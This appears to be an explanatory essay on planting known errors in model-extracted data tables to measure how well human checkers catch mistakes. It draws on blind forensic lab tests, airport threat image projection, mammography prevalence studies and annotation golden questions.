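| Changes 106 to 94 | Caught | Right |
| Changes 106 to 49 | Caught | Wrong |
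| Writes "this is the number assigned" and leaves 106 in place | Caught | None |
| Changes 106 to "106 people" | Missed | None |
| Changes 106 to 212, with the note "use the whole trial" | Missed | Wrong |
| Changes 106 to 100 without giving a reason | Caught, but marked as uncertain | Wrong |
| Writes "please recheck this report" | Missed | None |

An error counts as caught if the checker flags it, even if their correction is wrong, because they still saw that the value was wrong. In their experiment, Beck and colleagues likewise counted any value marked as incorrect, whether or not they had asked for a replacement. A wrong correction still leaves an error in the final table, so the audit should report separately how many of the caught errors ended up with the right value.

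A change to a planted error counts as a miss if the checker made it for some reason other than noticing the error. The person who replaced 106 with 212 had misunderstood the column and never noticed that 106 was the wrong count for the app group. Without this rule, cosmetic edits would count as catches. When the log doesn't include a reason, the fair solution is to calculate the detection rate twice, once with the uncertain cases as catches and once with them as misses. The same rules have to apply to real errors, or the seeding estimate will compare catches that were counted differently.

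Delaitre and colleagues scored bug-finding programs on a similar scale, from a miss through a vague hint to an exact match, and gave no credit for hints. In a second score, they also withheld credit if a program raised the same warning after they had fixed the bug. One program found 13 of the 75 Wireshark bugs, but for six of those it gave the same warning on the repaired code. They took this as a sign that the program was reacting to suspicious-looking code in general.

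A checker who flags every standard deviation will catch every planted error in that column, even if they can't tell wrong values from correct ones. To test for this, an auditor can give half the checkers a table with the altered value and the other half the same table with the correct value, since one person can't sensibly check both versions. If both halves flag the value equally often, the planted error didn't cause the flags.

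### An audit of 2,000 values

In an invented example, a model has extracted 2,000 values from 80 trial reports, and four people check 20 reports each. An earlier re-extraction showed that 45% of the model's errors were omissions, 45% were numbers taken from the wrong place, and 10% were the wrong kind of number, such as a standard error entered as a standard deviation. The auditor plants 25 errors of each type, with no more than two in any report and none in 20 reports.

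The checkers catch 45 of the 75 planted errors. They also flag 97 of the other 1,925 values. Two adjudicators look up all 97 in the trial reports and find that 60 are real errors and 37 are false alarms.

| Error type | Planted errors caught | Real errors caught | Estimated real errors | Estimated still in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 15 of 25 (60%) | 24 | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong place | 20 of 25 (80%) | 32 | 40 | 8 |
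| Wrong kind of number | 10 of 25 (40%) | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 45 of 75 (60%) | 60 | 90 | 30 |

Each estimate in the fourth column is the number of real errors caught divided by the detection rate for that type. The weighted detection rate is 0.45 × 60 + 0.45 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 67%, compared with 60% without weights. With the unweighted rate, the estimate of errors left in the finished table would have been 40 instead of 30.

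Because of the weights, the 75 errors are about as informative as 66 would be in a simple sample, and an assumed design effect of 1.25 reduces that to 53. The Wilson formula with p = 0.67 and n = 53 gives an interval of 54% to 78%. For false alarms, the auditor subtracts the estimated 90 real errors from the 1,925 unaltered values, leaving about 1,835 correct values.

The audit report could then be one page:

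| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Planted errors inserted and restored | 75 and 75 |
| Detection rate, weighted by type | 67% (95% interval 54% to 78%) |
| The same, with two unexplained edits counted as misses | 63% |
| Caught planted errors that got the right value | 41 of 45 |
| False alarm rate | 37 of about 1,835, or 2.0% (1.5% to 2.8%) |
| d′ | 2.5 (d_a with a slope of 0.5: 1.9) |
| Damage from the 30 missed planted errors | 18 minor, 10 major, 2 critical |
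| Real errors caught | 60 |
| Real errors estimated to remain | 30, or 1.5% of the table |
| Range for that estimate | 17 to 51 |
| Estimate if real errors are half as easy to catch | 120 |

The range of 17 to 51 reflects only the uncertainty in the detection rate. It would be somewhat wider if it also accounted for chance in which real errors the checkers caught. The case in the last row is more important than the range, because no number of planted errors can rule it out.

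The adjudicators also improved the table by correcting nine wrong values that the checkers had entered. The checkers had replaced 5 of the 60 real errors they flagged with another wrong value, and in 4 of their 37 false alarms they had replaced a correct value with a wrong one. In ordinary work nobody would have rechecked these values, and about 39 errors would have remained instead of 30. The audit also differed from ordinary work because planting 75 errors raised the share of wrong values from about 4.5% to 8%, and people may search harder when they keep finding mistakes.

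The team can use the breakdown by error type without relying much on the total. More than half of the estimated remaining errors are omissions, so the team could have a second person reread the reports just to check the entries marked "not reported". That person would probably catch fewer than 60% of the omissions, since someone has already missed them. To find standard errors recorded as standard deviations, a script that compares each standard deviation with those in similar trials would take less work than another reader.

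## Telling checkers about planted errors and how they react

The checkers in the invented audit caught 45 of the 75 planted errors. They might not do as well in an ordinary week if they knew about the audit, because people may work differently when they know they are being tested. Checkers who find out only afterwards may resent it.

### How much to disclose

A team can wait until the audit is over to tell checkers about the planted errors. It can instead announce that planted errors will appear in the next few months, without revealing exactly when, where or how many. Or it can tell checkers that a particular table is a test.

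Not telling checkers about the planted errors gives the truest picture of ordinary checking, but in a small team it works only once because the first debriefing reveals the method. It also tests colleagues without their consent. A declared test is fair and easy to run. It shows how well people can check when they are trying, which is useful for training but may have little to do with how well they check the fortieth trial report of the month.

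Most teams should announce the programme but keep the details secret. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, has done this since 2015. It announced publicly that analysts in five sections would not know whether they were working on a real case or a test (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016).

Knowing about an audit can inflate the score if checkers take extra care only with values that look planted. It can also make them check everything better, and then the higher score is accurate for as long as the effect lasts. To tell these effects apart, a team has to measure how many real errors checkers catch. Suppose careful re-extraction shows that they caught 50% of real errors before the announcement and 60% after it, when they also caught 75% of planted errors. The announcement may have improved the checking by 10 percentage points. The 15-point gap between planted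 and real errors would mean that the planted ones were easier to find or to recognise as planted. A new model or an easier set of reports could also explain the 10-point improvement, so a team with enough checkers should start them in the programme on different, randomly chosen dates.

### Scores on open and blind tests

The classic evidence that people perform better when they know they are being tested comes from drug testing. Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), in *Crisis in Drug Testing*, sent prepared urine samples to 13 laboratories through the methadone clinics those laboratories served, so the samples looked like patients' samples. For cocaine, the share of positive samples missed ranged from 0% to 100% across laboratories. The researchers concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests.

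In *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) tested 50 commercial laboratories both openly and blindly, and the blind results were again less accurate. A national study from 1977 had found the same for both missed and false findings. Some of the difference may come from handling rather than carelessness, because a blind sample goes through reception, labelling and paperwork like any other, and each step can add errors that an open test avoids.

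The Houston programme gives a better idea of how well a laboratory can keep its tests secret. A separate quality team prepares fake cases and sends them in through the police property room, aiming for about 5% of each section's work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts recognised 51 of the 861 cases completed by the end of 2018 as tests, or 6%. These figures exclude 40 checks that the examiners knew about.

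| Section | Secret tests completed | Spotted by analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
| Fingerprints | 141 | 4 (3%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| DNA and multimedia | 30 | 0 |

Many of the clues were unrelated to the analysis. The handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality team began writing with the wrong hand. Several blood kits arrived together with consecutive case numbers. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would hold one. One examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it.

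A little arithmetic shows how much such recognition matters. If checkers recognise a share u of the planted errors from clues like these, and catch the rest at their ordinary detection rate d, then

measured detection rate = u + (1 − u) × d.

If checkers ordinarily catch 60% of errors, Houston's overall recognition rate of 6% would raise the score only to 62%, and the 12% rate in firearms would raise it to 65%. If checkers could recognise half the planted errors, the score would be 80%. A few easily recognised planted errors therefore raise the score only slightly. However, the formula leaves out any general alertness, and the Houston counts include only the tests that analysts said they had spotted.

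Recognising a test doesn't always raise scores. Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them, and they can also answer "inconclusive". *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 blind cases in which Houston's examiners never declared a false match and never ruled out a true one. About four in ten comparisons were inconclusive, which the laboratory accepted as a satisfactory answer. Some of the items were deliberately poor in quality, so many of the inconclusive answers may have been reasonable.

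The psychologist Nicholas Scurich and several colleagues, including the laboratory's head, Peter Stout, then studied how examiners behaved when they recognised a test. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), their paper, *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), found that these examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive", which protects them from being wrong.

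This result needs caution. Only three of the 11 examiners recognised tests, and recognition was not randomly assigned. Items odd enough to be recognised as tests may also be harder to compare. Other researchers dispute the analysis, and the journal had opened an investigation by March 2026. The idea is still plausible, and people checking extracted data could behave similarly. A checker who suspects a test may write "please recheck this report" beside anything doubtful, which looks diligent but avoids judging whether the entry is wrong.

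### Does an audit make people check better?

Long before anyone checked an AI model's output, researchers studied whether feedback on planted signals improves vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. In *Artificial "Signals" as an Aid to an Inspection Task*, Wilkinson (1964) added artificial signals to a task that involved finding real ones. People got better at finding the real signals when they learned how they had done on the artificial ones. Without that feedback, the artificial signals helped much less. Airport X-ray systems that insert images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage use the same principle, since screeners promptly learn whether they caught each one.

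Feedback could matter so much because, in ordinary checking, nobody finds out what they missed. A checker can approve the wrong sample size in every trial for two years without learning that it is wrong. A planted error with a prompt explanation gives them a chance to find out.

*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) studied a task closer to checking a machine's work. Its 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others only heard that it could. Those who had seen it fail later looked up more of the information they needed to verify its advice, but not all of it. Some participants followed the aid when it was wrong. Experiencing a failure seems to increase checking more than a warning does, but a sample of 24 can't show how many extra errors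 a review team would catch.

A single trick question can change how people work. Some surveys include trap questions, whose instructions tell readers to ignore the obvious question and click somewhere else. In *It's a Trap!*, Hauser and Schwarz (2015) gave people reasoning puzzles either before or after a trap question. People who saw the trap first did better on the puzzles, apparently because it made them suspicious of easy answers. Noticing a planted error might likewise make a checker more suspicious of the next few values, and the audit would then no longer measure ordinary checking.

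None of these experiments shows that the gains last, because the researchers measured performance only during the task or soon after the training. A team that wants lasting alertness would probably have to keep planting errors and giving feedback. Some of the benefit could disappear when the planting stops and wrong values become rarer.

Changes to the procedure don't depend on anyone staying alert. In one Houston test, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work on a drug package, so the laboratory had evidence technicians look for that box too. In another, an analyst copied only parts of the text messages from a phone, and the laboratory rewrote its instructions. Hundl and colleagues count every completed test as satisfactory, so a team that looked only at its pass rate would have missed both problems. If people miss wrong sample sizes in an extraction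 audit, adding a column for the number assigned beside the number analysed will probably help for longer than reminding them to be careful.

### Hunting for the planted error

The director of the Houston laboratory made a standing bet with the staff. An analyst who correctly reported a test got a $10 coffee-shop gift card, and one who mistook a real case for a test owed the director a dollar. The laboratory wanted to know which disguises had failed so that it could improve them. Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the reward also made analysts hyperaware of the programme.

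With tests making up 5% of cases, a blind guess that a case is a test loses 45 cents on average. But a guess becomes profitable once the chance of a test exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%, so the analyst has a reason to think about any small oddity in the paperwork, which takes attention away from the evidence.

A review team shouldn't copy the bet. To learn whether checkers can recognize planted errors, it can let them tick "suspected plant" when they flag a value, without offering a prize. The auditor then compares how often checkers tick the planted and real errors they catch. If they tick 20% of the planted errors and 18% of the real ones, they can't tell the two apart. If they tick 60% and 5%, the planted errors need better disguises, and the auditor should report the detection rate with and without the ticked planted errors.

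Telling checkers how many errors were planted can cause another problem. A checker who knows that a table contains three may stop looking carefully after finding them, or may find only two and flag a correct value to reach three. The same can happen if checkers merely assume that there must be something to find.

*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a 2023 test for firearms examiners in which none of the four questioned bullets came from the gun in question. For the three difficult bullets, 19% of the answers were false matches. When a professional committee asked examiners what had gone wrong, it learned that some had assumed a match had to be present, while others had misunderstood their laboratory's rules on inconclusive answers and felt obliged to guess. Checkers need to know that some tables contain no planted errors,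 and that they may leave a value unflagged if they find nothing wrong with it.

The most harmful reaction would be for a checker to leave a suspected planted error uncorrected, assuming the auditor will remove it. If the checker is mistaken, a real error stays in the table. So the rule has to be that checkers correct every wrong value, wherever they think it came from.

### Hidden questions, bonuses and shared answers

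Companies that pay people to label data for AI training often mix in questions with known answers, called golden questions. These companies' experience is useful because the workers have money at stake and sometimes a reason to cheat.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends hidden questions that have a definite answer and look like the rest of the work. The researchers compared two kinds of hidden question in an experiment with 90 online workers. One kind looked like ordinary questions, and the other contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Workers who got all the hidden questions right were more accurate on ordinary questions than workers who got at least one wrong, and this gap was wider for the realistic kind. The researchers take this to suggest that realistic questions influence behaviour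 more strongly, but it may only mean that such questions better distinguish careful workers from careless ones.

They also worked out mathematically how a worker responds to a bonus for passing the hidden test. The worker weighs the bonus against the effort of being careful. If the number of hidden questions grows while the pass mark stays fixed, chance affects the result less, so the worker can safely reduce their effort until they would score just above the mark.

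Suppose a review team pays a bonus for catching at least 80% of planted errors. A checker whose true detection rate is 95% will almost certainly pass with 20 planted errors. If that checker relaxes to 85%, the chance of passing falls to 83%. With 200 planted errors, the same relaxed checker passes about 98% of the time. The larger test measures detection rates more precisely, but it also makes it safer for checkers to relax toward the pass mark. Beck and colleagues' 75 pence bonus also had no clear effect, and together these points are a fair argument against paying for scores.

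Workers can also share the answers. Companies tend to reuse golden questions because good ones take time to write, so a question that keeps turning up is probably a golden one. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, designed a scheme in which workers pool the questions they have seen and software picks out the repeats. Liu and colleagues cite this work when they recommend at least a few tens of golden questions.

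Two members of a review team who sit near each other can recognise a planted error if both receive it. Two Houston drug analysts at nearby desks noticed that their samples gave almost identical readings and realised that they had been given the same test. Supervisors now assign such cases to analysts who sit apart. An auditor who gives several people the same planted error, perhaps to compare two teams, should debrief them all at the same time. Once checkers have seen the answer to a planted error, the auditor should stop using it.

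It is harder to tell how much people resent such tests. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes forensic analysts who enjoyed competing with the quality team and were keen to explain how they had beaten it, although some critics had predicted that analysts would refuse to take part. By then the director had paid out about a dozen gift cards and collected a couple of dollars. This account relies mainly on interviews with the laboratory's managers, and an analyst who hated the programme might not have told them. The programme has at least survived. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) lists about 150 toxicology tests for 2025.

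### The Linux kernel patches

Testing people without their consent can go much worse. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, tested whether someone could slip security flaws into open-source software. They chose the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Under invented names, they sent its maintainers a handful of patches (proposed changes to the code) that were meant to fix a small bug while creating a new weakness. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, didn't know they were part of an experiment. The researchers said they stepped in before anyone could merge the flawed code.

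The maintainers reacted in April 2021, after another member of the same research group submitted some poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, thought they were part of the experiment. He barred contributions from the university and began removing its earlier ones. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits*, from the conference that had accepted it.

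Developers then had to re-review 435 earlier contributions from the university. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported that the great majority were sound and 39 needed fixing. None of the deliberate flaws had reached the kernel, but the experiment created a great deal of work for volunteers and cast suspicion on years of honest contributions by people who had nothing to do with it.

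Wu and Lu asked a reasonable question, and announcing each flawed patch would have ruined the test. But they could have asked the project's leaders for permission without telling individual reviewers the details. An auditor inside a review team has much more authority over the work than they had over Linux, but still needs agreement from the checkers, whoever leads the review, and any outside group that uses the table. If one of those groups refuses, the auditor should plant errors only in a separate copy that the group never receives.

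Consent to planted errors doesn't prevent their accidental release. The Houston laboratory had the cooperation of the police and kept an internal list of test DNA profiles to keep them out of CODIS, the national DNA database. In April 2025 the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025) considered a report from the laboratory that it had accidentally uploaded two of them. The commission accepted the laboratory's explanation and corrective actions and took no further action. A review team could similarly let a planted value into a public data repository, so agreement from the users can't replace the export block.

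Planted errors can also involve outsiders in smaller ways. Houston's fake cases carry the names of real police officers who have agreed to this, and the quality team warns the officer each time in case an analyst calls with a question. A conscientious checker who finds a strange value may write to the trial's authors, who would then waste time looking for a mistake that the auditor had planted. The auditor should see such letters before they are sent.

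### A notice for checkers

Checkers should get a notice like this one at least a few weeks before the auditor plants any errors, with time to ask questions. The dates and the number of days are only examples.

> **Planted errors in extraction tables, 1 March to 31 August.** During these months, the auditor will sometimes change or delete values in a table before you check it, so that we can find out which kinds of error our checking misses. We won't tell you which tables contain planted errors or how many there are, and some tables will have none. Please check as you normally would and correct every wrong value, even if you think someone planted it. You can tick "suspected plant" if you like, and this won't affect your result. Please don't discuss suspected plants with other checkers until we have debriefed everyone, and please speak to the auditor before asking a trial's authors about a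 value. The auditor will remove every planted error before we use the data. Within five working days of finishing a table, you will see which errors you caught and missed, and where the right answers are. If you disagree with the auditor's answer, a second person will look at it. Only you and the auditor will see your results, and we won't use them for pay, appraisal or discipline. If you would rather not take part, you can tell the auditor by 15 February, without giving a reason, and we will give you tables without planted errors.

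A manager who can't keep one of these promises should change the notice before sending it. Privacy is especially hard to promise in small teams. If a team has only two checkers and the manager publishes the team's total, each checker can subtract their own result to find the other's. In that case the notice should say that colleagues may be able to guess each other's results.

### Debriefing, consequences and publication

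The auditor should debrief the checker right after saving the checker's answers and restoring the table. After three days, the checker can still connect the feedback to a decision they remember, but after three months they see only a score. If several people are checking tables with the same planted errors, though, the auditor has to wait until they have all finished.

It helps to ask the checker whether anything looked artificial before showing them the answers, because hindsight can change what they say. The auditor can then open the study report at the right place and ask how the checker arrived at the value. Someone who accepted 106 people instead of 94 may have looked at the wrong box in the flow diagram or may never have opened the report, and each problem needs a different kind of help.

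Sometimes the auditor makes the mistake. A Houston analyst once correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The quality team had contaminated the sample while preparing it. According to Hundl and colleagues, every unexpected result in the programme's first years came from preparation, not analysis. An auditor should therefore investigate each surprising answer as a possible preparation error.

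This is one reason not to punish people for a low score. Another is that scores depend partly on chance. In the invented audit, four people shared 75 planted errors, so each had about 19. Someone who caught 11 of 19 has a detection rate of 58%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 77%. Even if all four were equally good, with a true rate of 60%, the best and worst scores would differ by about 23 percentage points on average. A manager who rewarded the top scorer and warned the bottom one would mostly be responding to luck. The rewards and warnings would also give checkers a reason to share answers, flag too much and hide their doubts.

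A serious objection is that keeping every result private could protect the checker but harm the patients and doctors who rely on the finished review. A team that knows one person approves everything unread can't go on giving that person outcome data. The team can deal with this without disciplining anyone over a score. If a checker misses nearly everything, the auditor can arrange training and have someone else recheck the affected tables without proving who was at fault. If page records and a conversation confirm that the checker never opened the reports, the manager can act on that as with any other neglected duty. The notice would need to explain in advance that the auditor may report such a case, or the promise of privacy would be false.

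A team that wants to publish its results should ask an ethics committee before it plants the first error, while the design can still be changed. Many institutions treat an internal quality check differently from research, but a paper about how staff behaved under a partly hidden test may well count as research on people. Wu and Lu's university ethics board exempted their study as not being human research, but only after they had sent the patches, and the exemption did not calm the maintainers.

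The committee will probably want to know whether staff can really refuse when their employer asks them to take part. It is better if the request comes from an auditor who doesn't manage the checkers. Checkers should be able to take part in the audit but keep their results out of the paper, and they should make that choice again after the debriefing, when they know the results. With only three or four checkers, removing names won't make anyone anonymous to their colleagues, so the paper should give results by type of error and leave out each person's figures.

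## Whether planted-error scores predict the catching of real errors

A seeded-error audit is useful only if its score helps predict how well checkers catch real errors. The best evidence comes from airports, which add pictures of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and can compare how often screeners spot them with results from tests that use real objects.

### Projected weapons at airports

Airport security screeners look at X-rays of huge numbers of bags and almost never see a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the object was a projection. If it was, the screener looks at the same bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. A message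 also appears when a screener fails to respond to a projected object in time (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). The screener's score is the share of projected objects detected, which is the same as a detection rate for planted errors.

EU rules (European Commission, 2023) forbid any sign that a projection is coming and require an evaluation of each screener every six months. The screener sees the results, and trainers must use them to work on that person's weaknesses. The public part of the rules contains no pass mark, but *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many airports set a minimum score. Screeners who fall below it must take extra training and pass an image test before they return to screening.

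Screeners are assessed on more than this score. Since January 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) has required every screener who renews a certificate to pass a standardised image test, either a theory test or an interview, and either a practical test or an evaluation of their daily work.

### How many images a reliable score takes

If people can be taken off the job for a low score, the score has to reflect their ability rather than which images they happened to see. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, using four years of records from a European airport that covered 1,199,838 projected images and 728 screeners.

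They measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance due to chance).

A reliability of 0 means the scores differ only by luck, and 1 means luck plays no part. To estimate it, the researchers randomly split each screener's images in half, scored each half, and measured how well the two sets of scores agreed across screeners.

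Reliability rises with the number of images, because good and bad luck even out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much:

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁),

where r₁ is the present reliability and r₂ is the reliability with k times as many images. On average, 125 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. With 214 images, k is 1.71, and the formula gives 1.71 × 0.7 / (1 + 0.71 × 0.7), or 0.8. The predictions closely matched the reliabilities that the researchers measured directly.

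| Reliability | Images needed, average | First half-year | Last half-year | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | 93 | 189 | Comparing groups, or a first indication |
| 0.8 | 214 | 159 | 324 | Decisions about one person, at the least |
| 0.9 | 481 | 357 | 728 | Decisions about one person, ideally |

The average screener saw 345 projected images in half a year. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners saw too few for a reliability of 0.8, and none saw the 728 needed for 0.9.

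The numbers rose because the screeners' scores did. As the average approached 90%, most screeners were close to the maximum, so their scores differed little. Suppose each screener sees 100 images, the average score is 80%, and true detection rates vary between screeners with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Chance adds a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, so the reliability is 6²/(6² + 4²), or 0.69. If the average then rises to 90% and the true rates vary by only 3 points, chance adds 3 points and the reliability drops to 0.5. Each score is more precise, but the scores distinguish good screeners from weaker ones less well.

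Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognize the images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. They advise replacing the easy images when the average detection rate nears 90%. A review team whose planted errors match the model's own errors shouldn't replace its easy ones, but it could add some harder ones to show differences in skill between checkers, as long as it excludes them from the estimated detection rate.

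### Covert tests with real weapons

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting projected images. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people recruited by its quality team tried to get real prohibited items through security. Buser and colleagues took the tests in which the item was in a bag and compared each result with the same screener's score on projected images from the six months before and after the test.

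Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests. The odds of finding it (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's projected-image score. If a screener with an average score finds the item 79% of the time, one who scores a standard deviation above average would find it about 85% of the time, and one who scores a standard deviation below, about 72%. The 95% interval for the increase in the odds is about 25% to 72%, so there is clearly a link, but its size is uncertain.

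Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives 1,184 covert tests of 474 screeners, while the methods section gives first 1,194 tests of 474 screeners and then 1,184 of 468. The last pair is probably right for the analysis, because only that pair fits the stated average of 2.53 tests per screener. The counts by weapon type add up to 1,483, which matches none of these totals. The odds ratio is 1.481 in the text but 1.463 in the results table, where it matches the coefficient beside it. These look like reporting slips and make little difference to the main result.

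Two other reasons for caution are more important. The projected-image scores were higher than 79%, so a screener who scores 90% will probably miss more than one real weapon in ten. The researchers also had no usable false alarm rates. Someone who stops a lot of bags will do well on both projected images and covert tests, so part of the link between the two scores may reflect a willingness to stop bags rather than skill at spotting weapons.

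The difficulty of the test mattered much more than the screener's score. The researchers' model implies that an average screener at one of the checkpoints would detect a gun in about 82% of the easiest tests and 35% of the hardest. Some of that gap may be due to hindsight, since the quality team reviewed the difficulty ratings after it knew the results. Even so, the type of error will probably affect a review team's scores more than the choice of checker.

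Earlier research was less encouraging, though the new study has the advantage of being larger. Hofer and Schwaninger found reliable scores for checked luggage but not for cabin bags, where reliability was 0.58 at most. Mitroff and colleagues (2017) found a correlation of 0.31 between projected-image scores and covert tests in one dataset and none in another. A few covert tests per person can't measure anyone's ability precisely, so the true link may be stronger than a weak correlation suggests.

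Some projected images are also plainly artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and estimated that 34% contained a visible fault or an unlikely scene. A weapon might pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. The problem affected 65% of projections onto loose items in a tray but 8% of those onto bags. In data extraction, the equivalent is a planted number that doesn't fit the numbers around it.

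### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. When almost everything is harmless, people want stronger evidence before they report something and give up searching sooner, so they also tend to raise fewer false alarms. Airports use projected images partly to counter this effect, by making screeners see weapons more often.

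Planting errors in a table also makes wrong values more common, and the increase is large when the model is good. Suppose a table has 2,000 values and the model got 20 wrong, or 1%. Planting another 75 errors raises the share of wrong values to nearly 5%. If the auditor spreads the same 75 errors over ten such tables, the share rises only to about 1.4%.

The closest real example of a sparse audit comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were planted. The researchers gave each planted case a false name and a plausible history, and spread the cases over nine months so that the share with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to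 1%. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case.

In this ordinary work the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the mammograms showed cancer, and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them.

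This is strong evidence that the setting affects how many cancers people miss, but weaker evidence that rarity is the reason. The radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study, and their decisions affected no patients. False alarms were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. If the radiologists had only become readier to report a cancer, with no change in their ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue (d′), false alarms should have risen to about 42%. They may have read more carefully in the laboratory, although with 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases, the shortfall from 42% could also be chance.

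Evans and colleagues suggest using their method for routine quality audits. Some of their 50 cancers came from mammograms that a radiologist had passed as normal one or two years before anyone found the disease. A review team can usefully do the same by including real errors that a checker missed and a later re-extraction found.

The prevalence effect may be weaker in checking extracted data than in reading X-rays, because a checker can compare most values with one definite number in the report. Entries of "not reported" are an exception, because the checker has to decide how long to keep looking, and people tend to stop this kind of search early when they rarely find anything.

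A team could measure whether planted errors make checkers more alert by planting them only in randomly chosen weeks, then re-extracting the tables to see whether checkers caught a larger share of real errors in those weeks. This would take a lot of work, because the team would need about 350 real errors from each kind of week to distinguish a detection rate of 60% from one of 70%. If the model gets 2% of values wrong, the team would have to re-extract about 35,000 values in all. Most teams would do better to plant few errors and report how much the planting raised the share of wrong values. If a team plants errors all year, any extra alertness is part of its ordinary checking and no longer distorts the score.

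### Radiologists in tests and in practice

Breast screening programmes also use separate test sets, like the declared tests described earlier, because cancers are rare and it may take years of ordinary work to measure how many a reader misses. Studies comparing test results with everyday work have produced mixed results.

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms in the laboratory that they had already assessed in the clinic. They had done better and differed less from one another in the clinic. Evans and colleagues, however, found that people did better in the laboratory. Because these results conflict, there is no standard correction for converting a test score into an everyday detection rate.

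Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, tested ten expert readers in Australia on 200 mammograms each that they had reported on in the clinic in the previous five years. The readers' agreement with their own earlier reports was between 0.69 and 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Five other experts read one set twice under identical conditions, and their agreement with themselves was only slightly higher, at 0.77. Most of the disagreement between test and clinic may therefore come from the ordinary inconsistency of people reading the same image twice.

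The readers also tended to find more cancers in the tests, though the difference was not statistically significant. The selection of cases could explain this. The researchers aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had found and ten that the reader had missed, which set the clinical detection rate for those cancers at around 50%. Anyone whose usual rate is higher would probably improve on the second reading. An auditor who retests checkers on their own past mistakes would see the same false improvement.

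Test sets may still show who is improving. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* compared 41 readers' test results with changes in the number of cancers they found in practice. The share of cancers a reader caught in the test correlated with that change at 0.69. But the readers who improved most also tended to clear fewer healthy cases in the test, so some of them may have found more cancers by recalling more women.

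Immediate feedback may encourage false alarms. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists caught more cancers after a training set with immediate feedback, but also raised more false alarms. The sessions before and after training used different images, which may account for part of the change. An auditor who tells checkers only about the planted errors they missed could teach them to flag everything that looks slightly odd, so the debriefing should also cover their false alarms.

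### What a team can conclude from a score

Unlike airports, review teams encounter real errors often enough to count them. After an audit, two people can re-extract a random sample of the reports and see which of the model's own errors the checkers caught. Suppose the checkers caught 80% of the planted errors in which a number was taken from the wrong place, but only 18 of 30 real errors of that type, or 60%. The 95% interval for the real catch rate is 42% to 75%, which is below 80%, so the planted errors were probably easier to catch. The team should report the 60% figure for that type and make the next batch of planted errors harder to spot.

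Unless a team compares how well its checkers catch planted errors with how well they catch real ones, the score describes only the planted errors. The team can still reasonably start improving with the type of planted error that checkers caught at the lowest rate.

Trends in the scores are somewhat more reliable than any single score. If planted errors are always a little too easy, they inflate the spring and autumn scores alike, and the bias mostly cancels out when the two are compared. This works only if the auditor makes new errors by the same method each time, keeps the same mix and plants them at the same rate. A new model makes the comparison less reliable, because the real errors change while the planted ones do not. Rising scores, like those at the airport, may also mean that people are learning to spot the planted errors.

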